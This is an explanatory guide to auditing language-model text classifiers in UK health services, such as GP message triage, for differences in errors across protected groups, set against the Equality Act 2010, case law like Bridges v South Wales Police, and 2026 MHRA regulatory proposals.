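# Auditing language-model classifiers in health services for bias: comparing errors across protected groups under UK equality law

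## Language-model classifiers in health services and the errors they make

A language-model classifier is a computer system that reads text and gives it one label from a fixed set, such as urgent or routine, disease present or absent, or one of several countries of birth. Health services hold large amounts of free text in patients' messages, clinic letters, scan reports and registration forms, and classifiers can sort it far faster than staff can read it. A bias audit checks whether a classifier's labels and errors differ systematically between groups of patients, such as women and men or people of different ethnic origins. In Great Britain the starting point for choosing those groups is the *Equality Act 2010*, the main statute against discrimination.

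### Two ways of making a classifier

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, which words tend to occur together. This training also means it can treat two sentences as similar even when they share hardly any words. For example, if a patient writes "I'm gasping for air", a language model has a good chance of identifying the message as being about breathlessness, while a keyword search for "breathless" would miss it.

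One way to turn such a model into a classifier is fine-tuning, which means taking a fairly small model and training it further on texts that people have already labelled. The developer holds back some of the labelled texts for testing. *Evaluating the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Online Consultations* (Brown, Peek and Kontopantelis, 2024) describes PATCHS AI Triage, a deep-learning system that learned from labelled texts in this way. Made by the company Spectra Analytics, it sorts patients' messages to GP practices (family doctors' surgeries) by urgency. The company started in 2020 with 43,998 messages from 37,000 patients at 52 practices. It treated the urgent and emergency flags that practice staff had added by hand as correct, trained the system on 90% of the messages and tested it on the rest.

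These classifiers usually produce a score, and the developer sets the threshold at which a text is flagged. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also flags more texts by mistake. Spectra Analytics tuned its tool towards catching cases because staff and patients in its design workshops cared most about missing as few urgent messages as possible.

The other way needs no further training. The developer writes an instruction, called a prompt, for a large general-purpose model of the kind behind ChatGPT. Cardamone, Olfson and colleagues used GPT-4 this way to classify 4,553 terms from American emergency-department records in *Classifying Unstructured Text in Electronic Health Records for Mental Health Prediction Models*. Their prompt described the task, listed the permitted categories and supplied the terms, and a further step confirmed that each answer was on the list. The prompt was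 "zero-shot", meaning that it contained no worked examples; a "few-shot" prompt includes a few.

People still have to label some texts to test a prompted classifier, but hundreds or a few thousand may be enough. An auditor needs to establish the exact prompt wording and model version for a prompted classifier, whereas for a trained one the auditor needs to establish, among other things, which labelled texts it learned from. Changing the prompt or the model version creates a new classifier, so earlier test results may no longer hold.

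### Where health services use them

Sorting messages to GP practices is the British use that affects patients most directly. By March 2024, about 1,000 practices in England had PATCHS, and about 200 of those had switched on its AI triage. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) lists PATCHS and Klinik among several products that practices are beginning to use, and reports that people still review the final decisions. University of Manchester researchers plan to build new triage models for PATCHS by four methods, one of them a large language model, and to compare the models' decisions with those of clinical staff (*Improving the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Primary Care*).

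Hospitals have tried classifiers on their own records. In *Enhancing diagnostic precision* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT-4 the grading rules for thyroid ultrasound and had it assign a "U score", a grade of how suspicious the scan looks, to 14,248 reports from University Hospitals Birmingham. In *Robust comparative evaluation of 15 natural language processing algorithms* (2025), Stammers, Gwiggner and colleagues tested how well fine-tuned and prompted models could find all the patients with bowel disease from letters and reports in Southampton.

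Public health surveillance can use text from outside the clinic, such as restaurant reviews. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Public Health Classification and Extraction Tasks*, Harris, Laurence and colleagues (2024) prompted models to identify reviews that mentioned a possible case of stomach illness. Every review in the test contained at least one word linked with such illness, so a search for those words would have flagged them all.

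### The four possible results

Scoring a classifier requires a reference label, which is somebody's decision about the right answer. Practice staff assigned the reference labels for PATCHS in the course of their work, while Cardamone and colleagues had two mental health clinicians agree on the label for each term. A label error is a disagreement with the reference label, which can itself be wrong or open to argument. For instance, GPT-4 and the two clinicians disagreed about whether "chronic fatigue syndrome" belongs under mental or physical health, and two doctors might also disagree about that.

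With a yes-or-no label, each text falls into one of four cells. The table below shows these cells for a hypothetical 10,000 messages to GP practices. The proportion of urgent messages comes from 122,504 PATCHS messages to 80 practices, of which staff judged 7,922, or 6.5%, to be urgent or emergency. The proportion of urgent messages caught, 84%, is the figure Spectra Analytics measured on the messages it had held back. To complete the arithmetic, the table assumes that 10% of routine messages are wrongly flagged.

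| | Reference label: urgent or emergency | Reference label: routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier flags the message** | 546 (correct flag) | 935 (false alarm) | 1,481 |
| **Classifier does not flag it** | 104 (miss) | 8,415 (correctly left alone) | 8,519 |
| **Total** | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

A miss is a true case that the classifier fails to flag. A false alarm is a non-case that it flags. The base rate is the share of all texts that are true cases, here 650 in 10,000.

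Because urgent and emergency messages are rare, a single figure for accuracy reveals very little. Someone who labelled every message "routine" without reading any would be right 93.5% of the time but miss every emergency. In the table, the classifier wrongly flags only one routine message in ten, but there are so many routine messages that nearly two-thirds of its flags are wrong. The number of misses depends heavily on which test one believes. Spectra Analytics found in 2021 that the tool caught 94% of urgent and emergency messages at 14 practices that adopted it early. At that rate, the 104 misses would fall to 39.

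Some classifiers can also abstain, which means they return "unknown" and leave the text for a person to deal with. The UK Health Security Agency's *TB Country of Birth support tool* does this with unclear birthplaces. Abstentions belong in a separate row of the table. Leaving them out makes the classifier look better than it is and hides any group whose records are often sent for slower, manual review.

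### What the errors cost a patient

In PATCHS, staff and the software use the same definitions for three labels. A message is an emergency if its sender could come to harm unless someone resolves it within 24 hours, and urgent if the limit is 48 hours. All other messages are routine.

If the classifier labels an emergency as routine, the message gets no red flag and keeps its place in an inbox sorted from oldest to newest. Staff record their own triage decision on a form pre-filled with the classifier's answer, which they can change if they notice the error. The patient may also see self-help advice from the NHS website and can accept it and cancel the request, which then goes to a separate folder of cancelled requests instead of the practice's inbox. Such delays can cause serious harm. Brown and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 urinary tract infections in elderly patients, in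 which treatment was delayed in 13.4% of cases and delay was associated with a higher chance of hospital admission and sepsis.

A false alarm is less harmful to the patient than a missed case, but it still does harm. If the classifier labels a message as an emergency, the patient immediately receives advice to contact the emergency services, at any hour. If the label is "urgent" and the practice has closed, the advice is to contact NHS 111, the out-of-hours service. Somebody with a minor complaint may therefore spend a frightened evening in a hospital waiting room. False alarms also affect other patients, because the wrongly flagged message goes to the top of the inbox, above theirs.

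The two-by-two table merges two of the three labels, so it counts an emergency message mislabelled "urgent" as a correct flag. During opening hours, however, the sender of such a message gets no advice to contact the emergency services, and the message sits below those with red flags. An auditor of a three-label tool therefore needs a second table that separates emergencies from all other messages.

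*Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Natural Language Processing* (Anadria, Giachanou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes allocative harms, in which a system denies a group opportunities or resources, from representational harms, in which it repeats a stigma or stereotype. These harms would be allocative under that distinction, as would most harms from triage labels. A label such as "non-compliant" on a patient's record could easily cause both kinds.

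### Three questions that people confuse

"Is the classifier biased?" can mean at least three things, and a classifier can pass on one and fail on another.

Bias may mean that the classifier flags some groups more often than others. This is measured by the flag rate, the share of a group's texts that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly. Calculating it requires only the classifier's labels and the patients' characteristics, not reference labels, which is probably why it is so often the first measure used. But a difference in flag rates does not by itself show that the classifier is making errors. If 10% of older patients' messages are urgent and only 4% of younger patients' are, a perfect classifier will flag the older group's messages two and a half times as often, and forcing the rates to match would introduce errors.

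Bias may also mean that the classifier makes more mistakes for some groups. Suppose two groups each send 1,000 messages, 65 of them urgent, and the classifier flags 150 from each group. The flag rates are identical, but if the flags include 60 of the urgent messages from the first group and only 45 from the second, the classifier misses five urgent messages from the first group and 20 from the second. Auditors need reference labels to detect this difference. This meaning of bias is also the one most closely tied to patient harm. Extra misses and extra false alarms hurt a group in different ways, so the type of mistake matters too.

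The third meaning concerns whether the classifier changes its answer because of who the patient is. In a counterfactual test of this, a tester runs the same message twice, changing only the stated age, sex, name or other sign of identity, and compares the labels.

A classifier can give the same label every time in such a test and still miss more cases in one group. People who write English as a second language may describe chest pain in phrases that were rare in the training texts, and the classifier will do worse for them even though it has no information about who they are. Brown and colleagues report that PATCHS correctly handles misspellings such as "struglin for breth". This is somewhat reassuring, but a few examples cannot establish that PATCHS misses emergencies no more often for people who write that way than for anyone else.

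A changed label does not prove unfairness either. PATCHS takes the patient's age and sex as inputs by design, and there can be good medical reasons for treating the same words from a 75-year-old and a 20-year-old differently. An auditor who finds that age changes the label needs clinical evidence to judge whether the change is justified, and the counterfactual test does not supply it.

### The nine protected characteristics

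All three questions compare groups, and the Equality Act lists nine characteristics that define them:

- age, which can mean a single age or a range of ages;
- disability, meaning a physical or mental impairment with a substantial and long-term adverse effect on normal day-to-day activities;
- gender reassignment, which covers anyone who proposes to undergo, is undergoing or has undergone a process of reassigning their sex;
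- marriage and civil partnership;
- pregnancy and maternity;
- race, which includes colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins;
- religion or belief, or the lack of one;
- sex;
- sexual orientation.

Some protected characteristics are much broader than the tick-boxes on a form. Under the Equality Act 2010, people share the characteristic of disability when they have the same disability, so an audit that compares "disabled" with "non-disabled" patients could find no difference even if the classifier makes more errors for people with learning disabilities. Similarly, one racial group can contain several distinct ones. Poverty and first language are not protected characteristics, but both may affect how a person writes to a doctor, and auditors often examine them too.

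Researchers have studied the protected characteristics unevenly. Anadria and colleagues searched the literature in October 2023 and found 24 studies that applied a text-processing system to a clinical task and assessed its fairness. Most looked at gender and at race or ethnicity, fewer looked at age, and they paid little attention to disability. All the hospital data came from the United States. A British health body can use methods from this work, but it has little basis for assuming that the findings apply to its own patients, or that a classifier is unbiased on a characteristic because nobody has reported a problem.

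### What an audit produces, and for whom

An audit produces a written report on one version of one classifier in one use. The report sets out the error table for each group with enough patients to count, an estimate of how far chance could explain the differences, the results of any counterfactual tests, and a list of the characteristics the auditor could not examine, with reasons. It should end with a recommendation to use the tool, change it, restrict it or stop using it. A public body can draw on the report for its equality impact assessment, the written analysis of how a policy or tool affects people with different protected characteristics.

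The health body that wants to use the tool, the supplier or a research funder may commission the audit. The body's own analysts, the supplier or outsiders such as a university may carry it out. These roles are unusually clear in the PATCHS study. According to its trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *AI triage in general practice* (2024), the National Institute for Health and Care Research funds the study, the University of Manchester runs it, and one of its aims is to find out whether the tool works fairly for a diverse range of patients. Spectra Analytics supplies both the tool and the anonymised data.

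Benjamin Brown, who leads the study, is also part-time Chief Medical Officer of Spectra Analytics and owns shares in it. The protocol discloses this and sets out safeguards: co-investigators with no stake in the company, an independent steering committee, a plan published in advance and a commitment to publish unfavourable results. These are sensible precautions, and readers of any audit should look for similar ones, because the people who know a classifier best often have an interest in how it scores.

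A wider group of people relies on the result. Shaw and colleagues are writing their evaluation of AI triage chiefly for the Department of Health and Social Care and NHS England, but they expect regional health leaders, care providers and technology developers to use it too. The receptionist who sees a message without a flag and the patient who sent it also depend on an audit being done properly, though neither is likely to read it.

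## What UK equality law requires to be checked

The Equality Act prohibits discrimination against people who use a service, and it separately requires public bodies to consider equality when they make decisions, including decisions to buy software such as a classifier. A health body can break the second rule without breaking the first. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police for failing to check its facial recognition software for bias, although nobody had proved that the software was biased.

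### Which services and patients the Act protects

Section 29 bans discrimination by anyone who provides a service to the public, whether or not the patient pays, so it binds GP partnerships and private hospitals as well as NHS trusts. It also covers public functions that are not services to the public, which probably include much disease surveillance.

A provider can breach section 29 without turning anyone away, because under section 31 refusing a service includes giving someone a service of lower quality than the public usually gets. A patient whose emergency message waits in the ordinary queue because the classifier missed it has arguably received a worse service. An auditor therefore has to find out what happens to a patient after each label. The same model can delay treatment when it sorts incoming messages but may have no effect on anyone's care when it sorts old letters for a research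 project.

This part of the Act does not cover marriage and civil partnership, and it protects only adults from age discrimination. A parent could not bring an age claim because a classifier performs badly on messages about toddlers. However, the public sector equality duty has no general cut-off at 18, so an audit for a public body should still examine children's messages.

| Provision | Characteristics covered for patients | What the auditor tests |
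|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination (s.13) | Age (adults only), disability, gender reassignment, race, religion or belief, sex, sexual orientation. Section 17 deals with pregnancy and maternity. | Whether a patient gets a worse label because of the characteristic |
| Discrimination arising from disability (s.15) | Disability | Whether something caused by a disability, such as a way of writing, leads to a worse label |
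| Indirect discrimination (s.19) | As for section 13, without pregnancy and maternity | Whether using one classifier for everybody leaves a group worse off, and whether the body can justify that |
| Reasonable adjustments (s.20) | Disability | Whether disabled people face more than a minor disadvantage, and what the body has done to avoid it |
| Public sector equality duty (s.149) | All except marriage and civil partnership, which matters only for staff | Whether the decision-maker looked into the effects on each group before deciding, and has kept looking |

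### Direct discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another because of a protected characteristic. Good intentions are no defence. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James, who was 61, had to pay, while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords decided that this was direct sex discrimination because pension age itself depended on sex.

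The same reasoning could apply to a classifier that doesn't receive a patient's sex but does receive a field that matches it exactly. Most proxies match a protected characteristic less closely than pension age matched sex. Postcode and first language, for example, only overlap with ethnicity, so a disadvantage that follows from either is usually indirect discrimination. Names are harder to categorise, because section 13 also protects people from worse treatment because of their perceived race, even if the perception is wrong. A classifier that gives a patient lower priority when only the name changes may be treating them in a similar way.

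It is uncertain how courts will apply the words "because of" to a language model, since even its makers often cannot explain why it produced a particular label. A counterfactual test gives the most direct evidence available. If the label gets worse when the tester changes only the patient's stated race, another cause is hard to identify.

A health body can justify direct discrimination only when the characteristic is age. This matters for tools such as PATCHS that take age and sex as inputs. If the tool gives younger adults lower priority for the same symptoms, the practice can defend this as a proportionate way of treating the sickest first. If the tool gives one sex lower priority, the practice would have to argue instead that the cases are not comparable, because section 23 requires a comparison between people whose circumstances do not differ materially. A difference in medical risk between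 men and women would probably count as material, but the practice would need clinical evidence of it.

### Indirect discrimination and its justification

Most error gaps that an audit finds will raise the question of indirect discrimination. A claim has four elements: (1) the health body applies a "provision, criterion or practice" to everybody, such as ordering messages by the classifier's label; (2) the practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with others; (3) it puts the person complaining at that disadvantage; and (4) the body cannot show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

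Claimants do not have to explain why the disadvantage occurs. The Supreme Court settled this in *Essop v Home Office* (2017), a case about a test that civil servants had to pass before promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over at 37.4% of the rate of younger ones. No one knew why. The court decided that the claimants could use statistics to establish the disadvantage and did not need to find the reason for it. If an auditor finds that a classifier misses more emergencies among patients of one ethnic group, that finding is therefore legally important even if neither the auditor nor the supplier can trace the cause.

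An individual claimant must still have been affected by the gap in error rates. A patient whose message the classifier labelled correctly has not been disadvantaged, and a provider can try to show that a particular message was mishandled for an unrelated reason. Since January 2024, section 19A has also allowed claims by people outside the disadvantaged group who suffer substantively the same disadvantage as the group.

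If the gap is real, the argument moves to justification. In *Akerman-Livingstone v Aster Communities* (2015), a housing case about disability, the Supreme Court set out four questions, which translate readily into evidence about a triage tool:

- Is the aim important enough? Getting urgent patients seen sooner clearly is.
- Does the tool actually serve the aim? The body needs figures showing that urgent patients are seen sooner than before, and a supplier's accuracy figure does not show this.
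- Could the body achieve the aim with less harm to the group? Someone has to have tried the alternatives, such as a lower threshold for everyone, a different model, or a rule that staff read every unflagged message within two hours.
- Does the benefit outweigh the harm? This depends on how many people the extra errors affect and how badly.

The Court of Appeal confirmed in *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020) that saving costs is not by itself a legitimate aim, although an organisation's need to live within its budget can be. A practice will therefore struggle to justify using a classifier if its only reason is that the classifier is cheaper than a receptionist.

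An audit can help most with the question about alternatives, but it cannot answer it by measuring only one version of the classifier at one threshold. Testing two or three thresholds on the same labelled messages takes little extra work. Setting a different threshold for each ethnic group raises a separate legal problem, because it treats people differently by race. The health body, its lawyers and ultimately a court decide whether a gap is justified, not the auditor.

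### Two further rules for disabled patients

Under section 15 of the Equality Act 2010, a provider discriminates if it treats a disabled person unfavourably because of something arising from the disability and cannot justify doing so. For example, a classifier might label "arm gone again. cant. since breakfast" as routine when it comes from a patient who writes in short, broken phrases because of a stroke. The patient does not have to show that other people fare better. One badly handled message could be enough, so an auditor should not dismiss a clear failure of this kind merely because the group is too small for statistical analysis.

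The provider has a defence if it did not know of the disability and could not reasonably have been expected to know. This defence will often fail for a GP practice, because the diagnosis is in the patient's record.

Section 20 requires reasonable adjustments. When a practice puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, which the Act defines as more than minor or trivial, the provider must take reasonable steps to avoid it. Service providers must plan ahead for disabled people in general and cannot wait for a complaint. For a triage classifier, a reasonable step might be a telephone route that bypasses the tool, or a marker on a patient's record that sends all their messages straight to staff. The provider cannot charge the patient for the adjustment.

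An auditor can check whether the test messages included any from people with aphasia, dyslexia or a learning disability, or from people who dictate because they cannot type. If there were none, the body has little basis for saying it planned ahead.

### The public sector equality duty

Section 149 applies to public authorities and to other organisations when they carry out public functions. The UK government's guidance for decision-makers, *Public Sector Equality Duty* (2023), lists public funding among the signs that a function is public, so a GP partnership providing NHS care would be unwise to assume it is exempt. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces the Act, says in *Meeting your public sector equality duties* that the duty covers digital health tools that a public body is considering, already uses, or has others develop or run for it.

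The body must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate unlawful discrimination, to advance equality of opportunity, and to foster good relations between people who share a protected characteristic and people who do not. This means properly considering these aims and deciding how much weight to give them, but it does not require a particular result. A body may lawfully choose a classifier that works less well for one group, provided this is not unlawful discrimination and the decision-maker knew about the difference and considered what to do about it.

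Because the duty concerns how a body makes decisions, an auditor tests compliance largely by reading documents and comparing dates. Under UK government guidance, the assessment should happen before and at the time of the decision, so the auditor checks whether the body assessed the tool before signing the contract or only after a complaint. The auditor also checks whether the person who made the decision saw an accurate account of the findings. The duty falls on that person and cannot be delegated to an analyst, so even a careful audit does not satisfy it if the decision-maker never saw the findings. The duty continues after purchase, so the body also needs to set dates for reassessing the tool.

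A public body has to identify gaps in its evidence and fill them in a proportionate way, but the guidance warns against collecting diversity data indiscriminately. Data protection law adds its own conditions for using ethnicity or health records. In one example from the guidance, a council that wanted to close a library had surveyed the library's users and compared their ethnicity with that of library users across the area and of the local population. Residents complained that the council had not appreciated the effect on Asian users, but a court rejected the complaint, and the council did not have to investigate further.

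In England, a written equality impact assessment is good practice, not a legal requirement, but public bodies in Scotland and Wales have specific duties to assess impact. An English body still needs evidence of what it considered if someone challenges it. According to the EHRC guidance, English health bodies must in any case carry out a risk assessment under the safety standard DCB0160, and that assessment could cover bias.

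### Bridges v South Wales Police

The leading case on how far a public body must check its software is Edward Bridges's challenge to South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. Between May 2017 and April 2019, the force used a system called AFR Locate about 50 times at public events and in busy streets. The system scanned the faces of passers-by and compared them with a watchlist of wanted people. When it found a likely match, an officer looked at the two images and decided whether to approach the person. Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed that the cameras had scanned him twice. He lost in the Divisional Court in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020 on three grounds, two concerning privacy and data protection and the third concerning the public sector equality duty.

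The force had written an equality impact assessment in April 2017, before the trial began, but it had not considered whether the software might make more mistakes with the faces of women or people from ethnic minorities. An expert witness for Bridges, the computer scientist Anil Jain, explained that this can happen when a system learns from an unbalanced set of faces. He could not say whether it had happened here, because neither he nor the police had access to the training data.

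The force offered three answers, and the court accepted none of them as sufficient.

The force relied on the manufacturer, NEC. A witness from the company testified that the training set contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but NEC would not disclose the details because it regarded them as commercially confidential. The judges thought this understandable from the company's point of view, but it left the police unable to test the claim, and they could not delegate their duty to NEC.

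The force had also reviewed its own results, and its reviewer saw no sign of bias in the alerts. But the system deleted the data of everyone who did not trigger an alert, so nobody knew how many women or Black people it had scanned. Without those totals, no one could calculate a false alarm rate for any group. A health body would have the same problem if it kept only the messages its classifier flagged.

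Finally, an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The court considered this a useful safeguard but not enough to discharge the duty, and observed that people also make mistakes, particularly in identifying faces. Suppliers of triage software often say that a member of staff makes the final decision, but after *Bridges* a health body cannot use that as a reason not to test the software.

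The judges faulted the force for never trying to find out, either directly or through independent verification, whether the software was biased. They stressed that they had not found it to be biased. They said the duty requires a public authority to take reasonable steps to enquire into what it does not yet know. The absence of any complaint of bias did not help the police, because the duty is meant to stop a public authority from overlooking what it ought to consider.

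South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police later had the National Physical Laboratory test their facial recognition software. In 2023, the laboratory reported no statistically significant difference in false matches by race or sex at match thresholds of 0.6 or higher. At lower thresholds, the software falsely matched more Black people. The police could learn this only by testing the software at the settings officers would use, not from a supplier's description of its training data.

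A health body buying a classifier should therefore ask the supplier for error rates by group, the number of patients behind each rate, and enough access to repeat the test on its own messages. If the supplier refuses, the body can usually still run the tool on texts that its own staff have labelled, since this requires only the tool's outputs. It cannot safely rely on a brochure that describes the training data as "diverse". How much testing is reasonable depends on the stakes. *Bridges* concerned a new and controversial technology used on about half a million faces, and a court might expect less of a clinic that uses a classifier to sort parking queries.

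### No legal limit on error gaps, and the four-fifths ratio

None of these provisions sets a numerical threshold for deciding whether a gap in miss rates makes a classifier unlawful. People who want a pass mark often borrow the "four-fifths rule", under which a tool passes if the rate for the worst-off group is at least 80% of the rate for the best-off.

The four-fifths rule comes from American employment law. In 1978 four federal agencies issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which covered hiring tests. If an employer selected one racial group or sex at less than four-fifths of the rate of the group with the highest rate, the agencies would generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. Even in American law this was a rule of thumb, because smaller differences could matter if they were statistically and practically significant, and larger ones might not if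 the numbers were small.

British courts have never adopted the four-fifths rule. In *R v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Seymour-Smith* (2000), the House of Lords considered a requirement, in force until 1999, that employees have two years in a job before claiming unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, and a similar gap persisted for years. The ratio of 0.89 comfortably passes the rule, but a majority of the Lords decided that the difference was large enough to need justifying. The majority then accepted the government's justification.

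The ratio is also a poor fit for classifiers because it compares selection rates, which correspond to flag rates and not to errors. The perfect classifier in the earlier example flags 10% of older patients' messages and 4% of younger patients', so it fails with a ratio of 0.4 even though it makes no errors. The classifier that flags 150 messages from each group passes with a ratio of 1.0, although it misses five urgent messages in one group and 20 in the other.

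The four-fifths ratio can hide a large difference in missed cases even when it is applied to the share of urgent cases caught. If a classifier catches 95% of urgent messages from one group and 80% from another, the ratio is 0.84 and the tool passes. But it misses 5% of urgent messages from the first group and 20% from the second, which is four times the rate. Anyone reading an audit that calls a tool "compliant" based on a four-fifths ratio should ask which rate the auditor divided by which, and should disregard the word "compliant" whatever the answer.

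### Deprivation and the health inequalities duties

NHS bodies also have duties on health inequalities, including those linked to poverty. Under the NHS Act 2006, as amended in 2022, NHS England (section 13G) and the integrated care boards that plan local services (section 14Z35) must have regard to the need to reduce inequalities in access to health services and in patient outcomes. NHS England stresses in its reference guide to the legislation that these duties are distinct from those in the Equality Act, so a body may need to consider both for the same decision.

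NHS trusts and foundation trusts have no equivalent statutory duty on access and outcomes, though their contracts and licences contain related responsibilities. They must still have regard to the wider effects of their decisions, including effects on inequalities (sections 26A and 63A). The right comparison for an auditor therefore depends partly on who commissioned the tool. An integrated care board that pays for triage software across a region has good reason to want error rates by level of deprivation, even though no one could bring a discrimination claim on that ground. Section 1 of the Equality Act, which is in force in Scotland and Wales, also requires certain public bodies to consider socio-economic disadvantage in their strategic decisions.

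Since the 2022 amendments, the duty on access has referred to "persons", so it extends to people who are not yet patients. An audit that starts from the messages a practice received can miss problems affecting homeless people or people without internet access, because they sent no messages.

### The meaning of "sex" since 2025

In *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers* (April 2025), the Supreme Court decided unanimously that "sex", "man" and "woman" in the Equality Act refer to biological sex, so a gender recognition certificate does not change a person's sex under the Act. Transgender people are still protected under the characteristic of gender reassignment, and can also claim if someone discriminates against them because of the sex they appear to be.

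An audit that compares women with men under the Act should therefore use biological sex, and should report on gender reassignment separately where numbers and confidentiality allow. The gender in a patient's record may not match their biological sex, since NHS patients can ask to change it. This mismatch will rarely alter the result of a comparison of thousands of women and men, but it can matter a great deal to an individual, for example if a classifier gives low priority to a transgender man's pelvic pain during pregnancy because he is recorded as male.

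In September 2025, the EHRC sent ministers a revised code of practice for services and public functions that reflects the judgment. Such a code has statutory force only once the minister has approved it, it has been before Parliament for 40 days without either House rejecting it, and an order has brought it into force. Courts must take a code in force into account where relevant, though breaching it is not in itself unlawful. An auditor should note which version was in force when the health body made its decision, and should not cite a draft as law.

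### Northern Ireland

Most of the Equality Act does not extend to Northern Ireland, where several older laws each cover different characteristics. An audit written for an English trust therefore needs substantive changes before a Belfast trust can use it.

Section 75 of the Northern Ireland Act 1998 is the nearest counterpart to the public sector equality duty. It requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to promote equality of opportunity, and its categories include political opinion and whether a person has dependants, neither of which is on the British list. Authorities publish equality schemes that commit them to assessing the impact of their policies. Protection for individual patients is narrower in some respects than in Great Britain. Northern Ireland's age discrimination law covers employment but not services. The Disability Discrimination Act 1995 still applies there,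 and it lacks the broader protection that section 15 of the Equality Act 2010 introduced in Great Britain after a 2008 House of Lords ruling, *Lewisham v Malcolm*, weakened the 1995 Act.

### Medical device rules and the proposals of 2026

Some classifiers must also meet the safety rules for medical devices, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. A tool that identifies which of a practice's patients need help within 24 hours probably qualifies, while one that searches restaurant reviews for food poisoning almost certainly does not. Recent MHRA guidance exempts voice software intended solely for tasks such as transcription or suggesting clinical codes for a clinician to review, according to HTN's trade-press article *National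 Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

Buyers may overestimate how much a product's status as a medical device shows about bias. Manufacturers themselves declare many AI products to be Class I, the lowest risk class, and no outside body examines them first. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in September 2025, concluded that this leaves the risks and benefits to patients poorly understood and that some of these products may need more oversight before use.

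The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. Its most important proposal on bias is to treat health equity as a critical aspect of a device's safety and performance. If the MHRA turns that into rules, a manufacturer whose classifier misses more emergencies in one ethnic group will have to fix this as a safety problem. Today it is treated as an equality problem, and the health body is mainly responsible for it. HTN reports that the Commission also recommended that contracts set out the risk controls each side has promised and that manufacturers report more regularly on performance. In the foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the chairs wrote that readers should view every recommendation in light of the aim that AI should narrow inequalities.

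The public may want more than the law requires. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes workshops in which the Health Foundation, a charity, discussed regulation with 78 people in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. The workshops produced five principles, one of which was that AI should not lead to worse care for any group. Taken literally, this principle is stricter than the Equality Act, which permits a disadvantage that the provider can justify.

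On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations and set out initial next steps for each, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The same day, the MHRA invited applications for a new phase of AI Airlock, its programme for trying out regulation on real products, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). That phase will concentrate on monitoring devices after they go on sale. Accepting the recommendations commits the government to act but does not by itself change what a supplier must prove today.

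Two other bodies had already called for more in September. The NHS Race and Health Observatory, an independent organisation concerned with ethnic inequalities in health, held a national roundtable in July and then called for the NHS to build racial equity into its use of AI and to involve diverse communities early. Its *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026) presents this as a condition of trust. Involving communities also helps an audit, because patients can point out phrases and ways of describing pain that staff who write test messages would not think of.

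In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing rules "patchy and confused" and asked for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. It objected that large technology companies have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot a risk. The Committee wanted responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. The government had two months from 14 September to respond.

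*Bridges* illustrates the Committee's point. The police had to answer for software whose training data they could not see, and the company that held the data was not the defendant. A GP practice has far less bargaining power than a police force, and the equality duty gives it no right to inspect a supplier's data. For now, the practice has to get access by contract or do its own testing.

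## Where bias can enter: model, data, software and people

Before testing anything, an auditor should map every step between someone writing a text and that text affecting a patient's care. The language model is usually only one of these steps. A form may cut the text short, a keyword rule may label some records before they reach the model, and a lookup table may convert the model's answer into a code. A fault in any of these can give the patient a wrong label, and a test of the model alone would miss it.

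An auditor can start by picking about ten real records and asking the person who runs the system to trace each one through it. The auditor notes what enters and leaves each part, which version is in use and how many records take each route. If 10,000 messages go in and only 9,400 come out with a label, someone needs to find the other 600 and check who sent them.

| Part of the system | How errors could come to differ by group | Check that would reveal it |
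|---|---|---|
| Incoming text | Staff describe some patients more negatively, or a form has too little room for some answers | Compare the wording and length of texts by group |
| Pretrained model | Its training text covered some places, dialects or conditions poorly, or contained stereotypes | Score the finished classifier on labelled texts from each group |
| Local training data | A group supplied few examples | Count each group's texts and true cases |
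| Prompt and examples | The examples resemble one group's way of writing | Rerun the same labelled texts with other examples |
| Keyword filter | Some patients use words that are not on the list | Have staff read a random sample of the texts it removed |
| Truncation | Some groups have longer records and lose more of them | Count the shortened texts by group and rerun them in full |
| Lookup table | It lacks some names or spellings | Enter known names from every region |
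| Threshold | True cases in one group tend to get lower scores | Compare miss rates at several thresholds |
| Reading of the output | A script rejects answers in an unexpected format | Keep the raw answers and count rejections by group |
| Reviewers | Some groups' records rarely reach a person, or reach one who cannot resolve them | Count reviews and changed labels by group |

### The pretrained model

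A pretrained model may have seen too little text about some subjects. Developers often filter sexual content out of training text, which could make a model worse at reading about sexual health. Partly for this reason, Harris and colleagues had models classify invented accounts of contact with mpox cases. Many of the accounts discussed sexual activity. The best open-weight model (one anyone can download and run) labelled only 53% of the accounts correctly. Filtering may not be the main cause, because the models also had to apply a detailed set of rules, and ten worked examples raised most models' scores by more than ten percentage points. If filtering does contribute, the errors would fall mainly on gay and bisexual men, who made up most cases in the 2022 outbreak.

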